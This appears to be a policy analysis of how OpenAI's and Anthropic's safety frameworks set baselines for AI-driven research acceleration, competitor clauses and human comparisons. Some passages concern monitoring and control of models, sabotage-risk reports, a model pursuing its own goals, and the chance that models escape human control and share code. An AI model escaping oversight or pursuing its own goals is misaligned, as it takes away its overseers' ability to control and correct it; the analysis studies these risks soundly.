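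On November 17, OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra High for self-improvement, the first time it had given that rating to a publicly released model. An unreleased model may have reached High earlier. Mowshowitz praised the company for admitting the rating and noted that it had increased monitoring and checks of the model's alignment, but he did not expect these steps to be enough if it mattered most.

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has sections on tests for the Critical level in biology and cybersecurity. Its headings for self-improvement cover tests for the High level and "additional informational assessments", but none is devoted to Critical. Test scores can show that a model does an engineer's work, but the High threshold depends on something larger, the model's effect on every OpenAI researcher compared with 2024.

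### Pretraining loss as a test of pace

One published measure of pace had passed the fivefold mark by then. METR estimated that OpenAI's pretraining loss had fallen about seven times as fast since early 2026 as it had before. The acceleration is more striking because loss normally gets harder to reduce as it shrinks.

If pace were defined by pretraining loss, the lagging indicator might already have been met when OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra only High. But the indicator concerns progress that a model causes, and larger training runs and earlier research by people also reduce the loss. If larger runs accounted for 0.1 of the yearly fall of 0.156, the remaining 0.056 would be about two and a half times the old rate of 0.022, and AI would have caused only part of that remainder.

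Pretraining loss also doesn't reflect improvements from reinforcement learning, which gave o1 and o3 their reasoning abilities. OpenAI uses these two models in its example of a generation. A company could move from one reasoning model to the next in four weeks without reducing its pretraining loss.

Another difficulty is that the framework uses 2024 alone as its baseline, whereas METR compared 2026 with several earlier years together. If the commentator gw is right that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years before its recent success, 2024 was probably an unusually slow year for this kind of progress, and the ratio to 2024 would be even higher than seven. But 2024 was an unusually good year for reasoning models, because OpenAI introduced the first of them and previewed the next within months. The same pace in 2026 could therefore be more than five times the 2024 level by one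 measure and less than five times by another. An average of several years would have been a steadier baseline while still being fixed.

METR's result gives OpenAI a good reason to publish its own estimate of how the pace of progress compares with 2024, including how much of the acceleration it attributes to AI. The result doesn't establish that OpenAI missed a Critical model.

### The promised rewriting

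OpenAI wrote in April 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached a Critical level. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced changes to the framework in August 2026, when Astra was near that level. The company wants the framework to bring together its safeguards for training and release and to fit future models better. It gave no date for the new text and did not mention the baselines of 2021 and 2024. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that most of the framework goes back to 2023, although the current self-improvement thresholds date from the 2025 revision.

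OpenAI does not appear to have released a new version of the 2025 text by early December 2026. Its November ratings still use that text's three areas and two levels, so the 2021 and 2024 baselines seem to still apply.

In its 2025 revision, OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework, saying it did not fit the definition of severe harm. It also moved nuclear and radiological risks to a list of research topics, which have no High or Critical thresholds. Neither change involved a baseline, but both altered what the framework covers more abruptly than baseline drift would have.

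Moving the years forward would loosen the thresholds considerably. If OpenAI replaced 2021 with 2025 in the biological threshold, the baseline would include GPT-5, and a new model that helped novices as much as GPT-5 does would count as adding nothing. For self-improvement, suppose again that the pace doubles every year. By 2026 it would be four times the 2024 pace, so a Critical threshold of five times the 2026 pace would be 20 times the 2024 pace. Readers would probably notice such a change, since OpenAI listed its main revisions in an appendix last time. The framework also lets OpenAI adjust its safeguards when a rival releases a dangerous model. Outsiders would find that harder to notice because the thresholds would stay the same.

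OpenAI might instead use perplexity as the unit that the pace test lacks, as it already proposes for shared safety standards. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports that the company has published how its own scores changed over time. Outsiders could use those scores to calculate a rate for 2024 and compare later years with it. OpenAI would still have to add a measure for reinforcement learning and decide how much of any faster progress to attribute to AI, to researchers and to larger data centers.

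## Anthropic's thresholds for AI research speed

OpenAI measures the pace of AI research against a single year, 2024. Anthropic has used more kinds of baseline in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which it published in September 2023 and has revised eight times since.

| In force | What Anthropic compares | Baseline | How the baseline moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| from September 2023 | help with catastrophic misuse | search engines and textbooks | drifts as those tools change |
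| 2023 to February 2026 | a new model's effective compute | the last model Anthropic fully tested | resets after each full test |
| October 2024 to February 2026 | a model's research ability | an entry-level remote researcher | drifts as the job changes |
| October 2024 to 2026 | a year of AI progress | the average pace from 2018 to 2024 | fixed |
| since July 2026 | a year of AI progress | the fastest sustained pace without much help from AI, and the pace to expect without it now | part fixed, part estimated |

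### From textbooks to the models of 2023

In the first version, Anthropic called for stricter safeguards once a model substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse "compared to non-AI baselines (e.g. search engines or textbooks)". Anthropic did not specify which year's tools to use. Search engines now put AI-written answers above their links, so a tester who gave the comparison group an ordinary search engine in 2026 would partly be comparing one AI model with another.

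The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on July 8 and gives a baseline year in one place, a footnote to its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons. That threshold covers models that could replace the rare experts whom a well-funded team would "otherwise" need to develop such a weapon. Anthropic explains "otherwise" as, for example, a world with access only to "the best AI models as of 2023". Unlike OpenAI's 2021 toolkit, this baseline includes GPT-4. The threshold for known weapons covers models that "significantly help" people with basic technical training, and Anthropic names no comparison tools or year for it.

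### When to test again

Until February 2026, the policy also had a rule, based on effective compute, for when Anthropic had to repeat its tests for dangerous abilities. Effective compute is roughly the compute a developer would have needed to build the same model with older methods. If a new model uses twice as much compute as the last one and the methods are twice as efficient, its effective compute is four times as high.

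Anthropic required a new full test when effective compute had risen fourfold since the last one, or after a set interval, originally three months. In October 2024 it changed the interval to six months' worth of accumulated improvements made after training, saying the shorter interval had pushed teams to test often instead of testing well. Anthropic also admitted that it had finished its most recent tests three days late.

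The trigger's baseline moves forward after each test, but small increases between tests still add up. If each release has 1.6 times the effective compute of the one before, the second release after a test has 2.6 times the tested model's effective compute and the third has 4.1 times, so Anthropic has to test the third. Resetting the baseline afterwards is also fairly harmless, because it affects only when Anthropic tests, not the danger threshold.

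The testing schedule depended on a safety margin. Under the 2023 policy, a model that passed its tests was supposed to be at least a factor of six in effective compute below the dangerous level. The next test was due after a fourfold increase, which left a margin of a factor of 1.5. In October 2024 Anthropic conceded that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish this buffer, and that its techniques could not predict one with confidence. It removed the sixfold figure. A fourfold increase still triggered a new test, but nobody could say whether models would reach the dangerous level before then.

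The trigger did have the advantage of being reached sooner when AI progress was faster. A fourfold rise in effective compute takes about seven and a half months if effective compute grows 9-fold a year, and less than four months if it grows 81-fold. Since February 2026 Anthropic has instead published risk reports every three to six months, with an extra analysis when it releases a model that it judges "significantly more capable" than those it has already analyzed. This wording lets Anthropic decide how large an improvement counts as significant.

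### The entry-level researcher

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), which took effect that October, added a threshold for AI research. A model would cross it if it could "fully automate the work of an entry-level" remote researcher at Anthropic, or if it dramatically accelerated AI progress. In March 2025 Anthropic split this into two thresholds. If a model crossed the lower, entry-level threshold, Anthropic had to identify the main risks from a model pursuing its own goals and explain how it had reduced them.

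An entry-level job is a moving baseline because it changes once AI takes over part of it. Suppose a junior researcher in 2024 spent 60 percent of the week writing code, 20 percent running experiments and 20 percent deciding what to try next. A model that takes over the first two tasks does 80 percent of that job. Anthropic's next junior researchers then spend their whole week choosing experiments and checking the model's work. The model is most of the way to the threshold when measured against the 2024 job, but still far from it when measured against the new one. The threshold could instead become easier to reach if Anthropic left its juniors only routine supervision. A written description of the 2024 job, with sample tasks, would have fixed the baseline.

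Anthropic's figures suggest that the job was changing quickly. Tom's Hardware reported that Claude wrote over 80 percent of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. In its October securities filing, Anthropic put the share for September at more than 90 percent. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that its engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021–2025. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, the company estimated that Claude, under human supervision, had led 26 percent of Anthropic's research and development work in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. That estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

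On February 10, 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the entry-level researcher threshold, but added that ruling out the threshold was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgments than it would have liked. Two weeks later, the company published version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a complete rewrite that dropped the threshold.

METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. According to the review, models had reached the top of the available tests, so the conclusion rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff. METR criticized the survey's size and framing, and cited its own earlier research on how badly people calibrate their answers to such questions. It also thought the argument overlooked the possibility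 that AI could greatly speed up research before being able to fully automate it.

A company invites suspicion when it drops a threshold just as it becomes hard to rule out that a model has crossed it. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz expects any leading laboratory to modify a threshold or otherwise ignore the crossing when a model technically crosses it but seems harmless. Mowshowitz would prefer companies to honor thresholds even then, but also expects them to act when a model is obviously risky without technically crossing one. Anthropic had already promised a report on sabotage risks for every model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, whether or not it crossed the threshold. The main duty attached to the entry-level threshold therefore survived, though no threshold now marks when a model can replace a junior researcher.

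### Two years of progress in one

The second research threshold of 2024 had a fixed baseline. A model would cross it if AI progress over one year matched two years of average progress from early 2018 to early 2024. Anthropic measured progress by the effective compute of the world's most capable model, which it estimated had grown about 35-fold a year in that period. Growth multiplies from year to year, so two years in one means squaring the yearly factor:

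35² = 1,225

Anthropic rounded this to a thousandfold increase in a single year.

In version 3.0 Anthropic kept the idea but worded it more loosely, as the ability to "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling either AI progress or researchers' productivity. In April 2026 Anthropic chose the first meaning and described the change as mostly a clarification.

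The choice mattered because doubling productivity is probably easier than doubling the rate of progress. Researchers who write code twice as fast may still have to wait for chips to run their experiments. METR researcher Kwa (2026) used the eightfold increase in code to calculate that coding agents alone had more than doubled the effective output of Anthropic's researchers by the second quarter. Others at METR disagree with the calculation, which assumes that each line of code is as useful as before. If Kwa is right, Anthropic would have met a productivity test by the summer, months before it concluded that it had met the progress test.

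The July text no longer mentions 2018 to 2024. It gives two ways to meet the research threshold. The first is that models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, which the company defines as within a factor of five. Like the entry-level test, this test has a baseline that moves over time, but it is much harder to meet. Anthropic concedes that adding earlier thresholds with milder consequences may be sensible.

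The second way is a doubling of the pace of progress, compared with two baselines at once. If P is the fastest pace Anthropic has observed over at least three generations of models without significant help from AI, and N is the pace it would expect now without such help, the requirement is

pace ≥ 2 × max(P, N)

Automated research must also plausibly account for much of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even faster progress.

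Anthropic illustrates a doubling with a hypothetical baseline in which effective compute grows 9-fold a year, so double the pace means 81-fold growth in a year. The choice of baseline period can matter a lot, because at the 2018–2024 rate of 35-fold a year, 81-fold growth is about one and a quarter years of progress rather than two.

P, the pace of progress before AI helped significantly, is fixed once Anthropic decides when that help began. N, the pace there would be now without AI, changes over time, and nobody can observe it because Anthropic can't run a copy of the company without Claude. Suppose P is 10 points a year on some scale of capability, and a chip shortage has cut N to 5. If AI then doubles the pace, progress returns to 10 points a year. That is twice N but no faster than P, so the threshold is not met.

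Anthropic changed the text in July to make this result explicit. It reasoned that if other factors keep canceling out AI's contribution, progress may well continue at a constant rate instead of accelerating. But if the shortage ended, N would return to 10, AI would still double it, and the pace would jump to 20, meeting the threshold with little warning. The rule partly allows for this, because Anthropic can act on expected as well as observed acceleration.

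Version 3.0 made a larger change to what Anthropic commits to do when its models reach a threshold. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that under the first policy, the company had committed to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. Since February 2026 it has separated its own plans from stricter recommendations for the whole industry, which it "cannot commit to following" alone. It argues that if careful developers paused, less careful ones would set the pace. For automated research, its own plans include regular tests of Claude's alignment, ambitious security research, and logging all critical development work and having AI check the logs for threats.

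### Estimates of the acceleration

In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic acknowledged a considerable speedup from AI but put it at less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less definite private version, in which the company gave a central estimate of just under two and wrote that exceeding two overall seemed plausible. METR read the private version and calculated a factor of 1.97 from its figures. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of July 15 were low but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold.

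In a separate investigation, METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewing employees and studying internal data to find out whether capabilities were rising faster than an earlier trend. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarizes the results. METR used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. It estimated that the score had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

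Other reasonable ways of analyzing the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR said this gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its later growth, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

The estimate also depends on which models are included. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic's system card for a Haiku model had estimated about 1.7, and that adding recent internal models raised this to 1.9. With public models alone, one could argue that capabilities jumped once, with the Mythos model, and then continued at the old rate. For this reason, Epoch AI runs its own test for acceleration on four versions of the data, including one with only models that beat every earlier release and another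 with only the leading companies' main numbered releases.

METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the acceleration. If the pace of progress has gone from 1 to 2 and AI caused 0.8 of the increase, the pace without AI, which is Anthropic's second baseline, N, would be 1.2. On these figures, Anthropic has doubled its past pace but is moving only about 1.7 times as fast as it would have without AI, so it has not met the threshold. The uncertainty in both estimates is large enough to reverse this conclusion. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded from METR's findings that Anthropic had crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the investigation.

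### How the trend window changes the verdict

Any estimate of acceleration compares an earlier period with a recent one, and the choice of periods can decide the result. Suppose a company's best model has these scores on a capability index.

| Date | Score |
|---|---|
| January 2023 | 100 |
| July 2023 | 103 |
| January 2024 | 106 |
| July 2024 | 111 |
| January 2025 | 116 |
| July 2025 | 121 |
| January 2026 | 129 |
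| July 2026 | 137 |

Four analysts could use these scores to ask whether progress has doubled.

| Earlier period | Points a year | Recent period | Points a year | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2023 to January 2024 | 6 | July 2025 to July 2026 | 16 | 2.7 |
| January 2023 to July 2025 | 8.4 | July 2025 to July 2026 | 16 | 1.9 |
| January 2024 to July 2025 | 10 | July 2025 to July 2026 | 16 | 1.6 |
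| January 2023 to January 2025 | 8 | January 2025 to July 2026 | 14 | 1.8 |

Only the first analyst finds a doubling. Anthropic's policy limits the choice of baseline to the fastest sustained pace without significant help from AI. If AI contributed little before July 2025, the baseline is the third row's 10 points a year, and the company is well below the threshold. If AI was already contributing significantly in 2024, the third row doesn't qualify and the analyst has to use 2023 instead. The company is then well above the threshold, provided that 2023 alone contains the required three generations of models. The result depends on when AI help became significant, and the policy doesn't define "significant".

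The evidence on that date is mixed. In August Anthropic was fairly confident that factors other than AI had caused the speedup of 2025. Popst noted in an Alignment Forum comment that the Epoch index had begun to accelerate at least 18 months before coding tools made researchers faster. Both points support counting the faster pace of 2024 and 2025 as progress without AI, which raises the baseline. But METR's earlier period runs to October 2025, months after Anthropic's engineers began using Claude Code. If Claude was already speeding up research by then, the baseline includes some of the effect METR was trying to measure, and 1.9 is too low.

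An industry-wide trend can also accelerate without any company speeding up. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* describes this effect in revenue. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold, so total revenue grew faster as Anthropic's share rose. The 2024 threshold had the same weakness because it tracked the world's most capable model. If a company that improves faster takes the lead, that measure accelerates even though neither company has changed its pace.

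### Meeting the threshold by expectation

On November 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 and judged in its system card that the model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day, the company told investors in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. Zinner (2026) concludes in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that both statements can be true, because the system card covers one model and the filing covers the company's research as a whole.

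Relying on expectations avoids the long wait in OpenAI's fivefold test, which requires several months of observed acceleration. Anthropic had reason to want an earlier signal, because on October 26 it had warned investors that it might notice a significant acceleration only afterwards. A week later it added that this had already happened. But outsiders can't check Anthropic's forecasts without seeing them. METR saw forecasts for a future model but could not describe them, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic's stated reason, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), was that the information could help other developers go faster. The filing doesn't identify the future models or give the size or date of the expected acceleration.

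According to Anthropic, the July text was still current on December 2. It requires outside review of any heavily redacted risk report that covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses the research threshold. Because Anthropic based its November decision on future models, it can still maintain that none of its present models is highly capable.

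## Safety rules that depend on competitors' models

OpenAI and Anthropic measure the speed of AI research mainly against its speed in past years. Some safety frameworks also contain a baseline pegged to the models that rivals have released. Under these frameworks, a company may lower its own safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model with weaker ones.

In October 2025 Williams and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a London nonprofit, reviewed the thirteen safety frameworks that AI developers had published. At least six referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors: those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon.

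### What the clauses allow

OpenAI added its clause to the *Preparedness Framework* in April 2025, and it still appears to be in force in December 2026. The clause applies if OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that another developer has a model with High or Critical capability but lacks comparable safeguards. OpenAI may then adjust the safeguards it requires in that area, provided this does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must acknowledge the change publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support that claim.

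Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing even a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one. OpenAI's clause on rival releases does cover Critical models, but OpenAI would still need stronger safeguards than the rival's.

Another passage in the framework could have a similar effect with fewer conditions. When OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group judges whether the safeguards for a release are sufficient, it considers the "baseline risk from other deployments", meaning the risk from rivals' models above the same thresholds. The group could accept somewhat weaker safeguards because of that risk, and the passage does not require OpenAI to announce that it has done so.

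Anthropic's original 2023 policy let the company loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe, and only in consultation with governments. A broader exception applied from October 2024 until February 2026. It let Anthropic lower its required safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent measures and in a way that seriously endangered the world. Anthropic reasoned that its own contribution to the risk would then be small. It promised that if it lowered its safeguards, it would acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

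In February 2025 Google DeepMind wrote that whether it adopted the protocols in its framework might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. It removed that line in September 2025 but kept a narrower provision about security, which mainly protects models from theft. Under this provision, the company may lower security for a model whose capabilities are not meaningfully different from those of publicly available models with weaker security. The provision's previous version, which the Frontier Model Forum quotes, required that the other models "have not demonstrably caused or contributed to severe risks". Unlike a harmless record, which is some evidence that a capability is safe, a rival's weak security shows only that protecting one more model may achieve less.

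Under its 2025 framework, Meta considers other models earlier, when it decides whether its own model is dangerous. A model meets the critical threshold only if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. By Meta's definition, such a scenario "would not occur without this particular model". If two companies each release a model that can guide a novice through making the same pathogen, an attacker denied one model could use the other. On a literal reading, neither model is then critical, even though the attack requires at least one of them. Williams and colleagues note that it is unclear how Meta applies the definition in practice.

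Safety rules that depend on competitors' models raise a problem that also arises in law. If a worker was exposed to asbestos at five mines, and exposure at any two would have been enough to cause the worker's cancer, each mine can argue that the worker would have fallen ill anyway. Some courts would still hold all five liable. OpenAI drew partly on Meta's framework for its own criteria, but its "net new" test avoids this problem by using what people could do without any frontier AI as the baseline.

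Microsoft compares a model with currently available tools, including open-weight models, which anyone can download. Amazon looks for a "material" gain over public research and existing tools, such as internet search, but does not specify whether rival models count.

### The case for matching a rival

If attackers can already get what they need from an unguarded model, safeguards on an equally capable one may achieve little. Safeguards can also be expensive. In August 2026 OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring system added about 20 percent to the computing needed for the work it monitored. If only one company adopts such measures, it may fall behind its rivals. Anthropic argues that a careful company that fell behind would also lose its ability to do safety research.

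Scientists sometimes reason similarly that if several laboratories already work with a dangerous virus, one more adds relatively little risk. But those laboratories are strictly regulated, whereas an AI company would be applying the argument to itself. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to let it relax safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths.

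The argument is strongest for security when the rival's model is open-weight. A thief gains little by stealing a model if an equally capable one is free to download, and the company can test the free one directly. The EU's Code of Practice, which helps companies comply with the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, appears to allow this comparison. According to Williams and colleagues, its security commitment lets companies assess risk relative to open models, but it is less clear whether they may do the same for safety measures, such as training a model to refuse dangerous requests. Google DeepMind's provision also covers only security, but it may be broader because "publicly available" could include models that people can use online but not download.

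### Three things to establish

A company that wants to lower its safeguards without raising total risk has to show that a rival's model has crossed the capability threshold, that the rival's safeguards are weaker, and that total risk would stay about the same. Williams and colleagues found that the frameworks don't explain how companies would show this.

Companies struggle to determine whether even their own models have crossed a capability threshold. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards while it was still determining whether the model had crossed the relevant one. For a rival's model, a company may have to rely solely on published results, which can be incomplete or exaggerated. OpenAI and Anthropic have tested each other's models, which helps, but such tests require the rival's cooperation.

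A company that is unsure whether its own model is dangerous acts cautiously by treating it as dangerous. If it treats a rival's model as dangerous on the same evidence, it gains a reason to lower its own safeguards. Doubt about a rival's model therefore calls for the opposite response, which makes OpenAI's requirement of rigorous confirmation important.

Safeguards are harder still to compare because companies keep some of them secret. A tester who gets a dangerous answer from a rival's chatbot can't tell whether the rival would have closed the account later. Two companies can also use different techniques and get equally good results. Williams and colleagues add that companies seem to lack rigorous ways to measure even their own safeguards.

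To show that total risk would stay about the same, a company must decide how large an increase it would accept, then work out which safeguards it can relax, and by how much, without exceeding that limit. OpenAI's limit is a "meaningful" increase and Anthropic's was a "small" one, but neither company gave a number.

If a company had an independent 80 percent chance of being right about each of the three points, it would be right about all of them only about half the time (0.8³ ≈ 0.51). Its errors are also likely to lead to weaker safeguards, because the company saves money if it concludes that the rival is less careful.

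### When another unguarded model adds risk

According to Williams and colleagues, even if the rival's model is as capable and less protected, total misuse risk stays the same only if attackers know about that model, can switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both models together.

Suppose 100 people want a model's help with a biological weapon. Forty know that the rival's model will provide it, and 30 of those 40 have the equipment and skill to run that model. The company's safeguards are stopping the other 70 from getting help. If the company removes its safeguards, the number who can get help could rise from 30 to 100, even though an equivalent model was available all along.

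Williams and colleagues consider the first two conditions questionable. Information about a model's dangerous abilities may not be public, and people used to chatbots may find it hard to set up an open-weight model. They think the third is unlikely to hold, because people can do more harm by combining models with different strengths than by using one alone. The first two conditions probably come closest to holding for a well-funded state program, which can search for the best model and run it. They are less plausible for the novices in OpenAI's threshold for biological weapons.

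The argument is weaker for accidents, because the number of accidents depends on how many people use an unsafe model. Suppose a chatbot without safeguards seriously harms 5 users per million each year, for instance by giving bad medical advice, and one with safeguards harms 1 per million. A rival with 50 million users and no safeguards harms 250 people a year. A company with 200 million users and safeguards harms 200. If the company drops its safeguards because the rival has none, it harms 1,000 of its own users instead, and the total across both companies rises from 450 to 1,250.

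OpenAI's clause covers only the framework's three areas of severe harm, so it does not apply to ordinary accidents of this kind. But one of those areas is self-improvement, and the argument also fails for the risk that a model escapes human control. If each model independently has a 1 percent chance of escaping, the chance that at least one escapes is about 2 percent with two models and about 9.6 percent with ten (1 − 0.99¹⁰). The risk could be higher if escaped models exchanged code or made each other's behavior worse.

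### Race to the bottom and risk creep

A clause tied to rivals' safeguards lets the least careful developer set the baseline. Suppose three companies block 99 percent of dangerous requests and a fourth releases an equally capable model that blocks 80 percent. If the three have clauses like OpenAI's and conclude that total risk would not meaningfully rise, each can lower its rate to 81 percent, letting through 19 percent of dangerous requests instead of 1 percent.

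OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the rival stops the three companies from undercutting one another or the fourth. But if a fifth developer releases a model that blocks only 60 percent, the three could lower their own rates again, to 61 percent. The clause also doesn't require OpenAI to restore its safeguards if the rival improves.

The decline could also be gradual. Several companies might each make a change that adds little risk, with the same cumulative result as the ten small steps in the opening example. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, warned about this "risk creep" in *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (June 2025). The forum's members at the time were the six companies that Williams and colleagues later identified.

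The forum also said that a fixed baseline could hold back careful developers while others proceed with weaker safeguards, and that it does not account for changes in the threat unrelated to AI. The forum did not choose between fixed and moving baselines but thought that companies would benefit from a common approach.

Lowering safeguards could also expose a company to lawsuits. Introducing a safeguard shows that the company recognized the risk, so if it later removes the safeguard because of a rival, it can't easily claim that the harm was unforeseeable.

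### Pre-AI and post-AI baselines

Jide Alaga and Michael Chen distinguish between pre-AI and post-AI baselines, which helps to show that a comparison with rivals leaves out the risk existing models have already added. Suppose 10 percent of novices can complete a dangerous task with the technology of 2023, 45 percent with the riskiest model already available, and 47 percent with a new model. The new model raises the success rate by 2 percentage points over the riskiest available model, but by 37 points over the technology of 2023.

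| Baseline | Success at the baseline | Success with the new model | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-AI (technology of 2023) | 10% | 47% | 37 points |
| Post-AI (riskiest available model) | 45% | 47% | 2 points |

The 2-point increase is relevant to whether withholding the new model would help much. A government deciding whether to intervene would need to know the 37-point increase, which shows how much AI as a whole has raised the danger. A company that reports only the 2-point increase can make a dangerous situation look safe.

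In *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, Alaga and Chen recommend that developers state which baseline they use and be more open about the factors behind the risk. They also want developers to prepare to reduce total risk by the time it becomes unacceptable. This last recommendation is the hardest to carry out under a post-AI baseline, because each company can correctly say that its own contribution is small.

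A framework can also use a fixed baseline at one stage and a moving one at another. OpenAI compares a model with the tools of 2021 to decide whether it is High in biology, then may consider competitors' models when deciding how strongly to safeguard it. According to the Frontier Model Forum, Anthropic's 2025 policy used a fixed 2023 baseline to assess risk before safeguards, and its competitor clause applied afterwards. A model could therefore lose some of its safeguards while still being rated dangerous.

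### The rail principle

European transport regulators, particularly in rail, also compare new systems with existing ones, but they use the comparison to keep safety from falling. The principle is called GAMAB, from the French *globalement au moins aussi bon* ("globally at least as good").

If the best existing signaling system has two dangerous failures a year, a new one for the same line may have at most two. If the new system has only one, the limit for the next system becomes one. A railway elsewhere with ten failures a year doesn't affect the limit. "Globally" means the comparison covers the whole system, so engineers can accept more risk in one part if they reduce it in another.

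Competitor clauses permit a company to lower its safety toward that of the weakest comparable rival, while GAMAB requires a builder to match the state of the art. Both baselines depend on other systems, but only competitor clauses allow safety to fall.

The Frontier Model Forum suggested that AI companies commit to keeping their safety standards "as stringent as the current ecosystem baseline" and to sharing enough information for others to do the same. The effect would depend on how companies defined that baseline. If three developers block 99, 95 and 80 percent of dangerous requests, the baseline could be the highest, middle or lowest of those figures.

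GAMAB would also be less protective for AI than it is for railways. A new signaling system usually replaces an old one, so total risk stays the same if the two are equally safe, whereas a new AI model is usually added to the many already in use. Ten models that each have a 1 percent chance of causing a disaster would all pass the test, but their combined risk is almost ten times that of one model.

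### Anthropic's new starting point

Anthropic removed its old clause in February 2026 and reversed how its commitments depend on competitors. GovAI explains that under the old policy, Anthropic started with strong safeguards for future models and could lower them if rivals did less. It now starts with weaker commitments and will add stronger safeguards if its rivals do or if it has a clear lead. It did not lower the safeguards already in place.

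The current policy describes three situations involving competitors, two of which concern "highly capable" models, those above its AI research threshold.

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| It has a highly capable model, or soon will, and clearly no competitor is close | make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay work until it can |
| All competitors that have such a model, or soon will, can make strong safety arguments | match or exceed their overall risk reduction, and delay work until it can |
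| A competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay work |

The commitment to match a better safeguard is the closest to GAMAB, since a careful competitor can raise Anthropic's standard. A single careless competitor is enough to end the commitment to match all competitors. If several companies are close together and one has poor safeguards, which is the situation the old competitor clause was for, Anthropic has not committed to delaying anything.

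Anthropic's November finding on AI research rests on expected models, so it could meet the first situation's condition that Anthropic will soon have a highly capable model. Anthropic would also need clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. A week after the finding, OpenAI gave GPT-6.2 Astra a High rating for self-improvement, which makes such evidence harder to find.

GovAI at first reacted negatively to the rewrite, but came to see it as more honest than keeping a promise that Anthropic would not follow. It pointed out that the old clause gave Anthropic an incentive to argue that its marginal risk was small even when it wasn't. It still worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

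Anthropic can still use marginal risk to justify going ahead when it considers the industry's total risk high, but its policy now sets procedures for doing so. Its risk report must compare its models and safeguards with competitors', explain how the comparison affected its decision, and describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the marginal-risk argument plays a major role, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the report. These procedures make the reasoning easier to examine but do not limit how far risk can rise.

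The policy also explicitly allows Anthropic to be more cautious than these commitments require by pausing outside the three situations. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that on November 30, 2026, the company paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up.

### Use of the clauses so far

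Neither Williams and colleagues' 2025 survey nor GovAI's 2026 analysis describes a company lowering its safeguards under a competitor clause. When OpenAI announced its slowdown over Astra in August 2026, it mentioned the "great cost" of stronger safeguards but said nothing about rivals' safeguards.

If OpenAI used its clause, it would have to acknowledge this publicly. Outsiders would be less likely to notice a similar decision at Meta or Microsoft, because those companies can take other models into account when they decide whether a model is dangerous in the first place. A model that would have crossed the threshold a year earlier could stay below it, so the company would have no safeguards to lower.

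## Human performance as the baseline in trials and tests

Many safety thresholds compare a model with people rather than with a rival's model. OpenAI's biological threshold depends on how much a model helps novices, and Anthropic's former research threshold depended on whether a model could do a junior researcher's job. To apply such a threshold, evaluators have to recruit people, set them tasks and decide which tools they may use. Each of these choices affects the baseline, which also changes as people get used to AI.

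### Choosing and equipping the people

Published human baselines often leave out basic details of how people were tested. *HumanVQA* (2026) audited the reports on 101 benchmarks for models that interpret images. Only 49 gave a human baseline, and only one of those stated a time limit. For the other 48, readers can't tell whether the model was compared with people who studied each image or only glanced at it.

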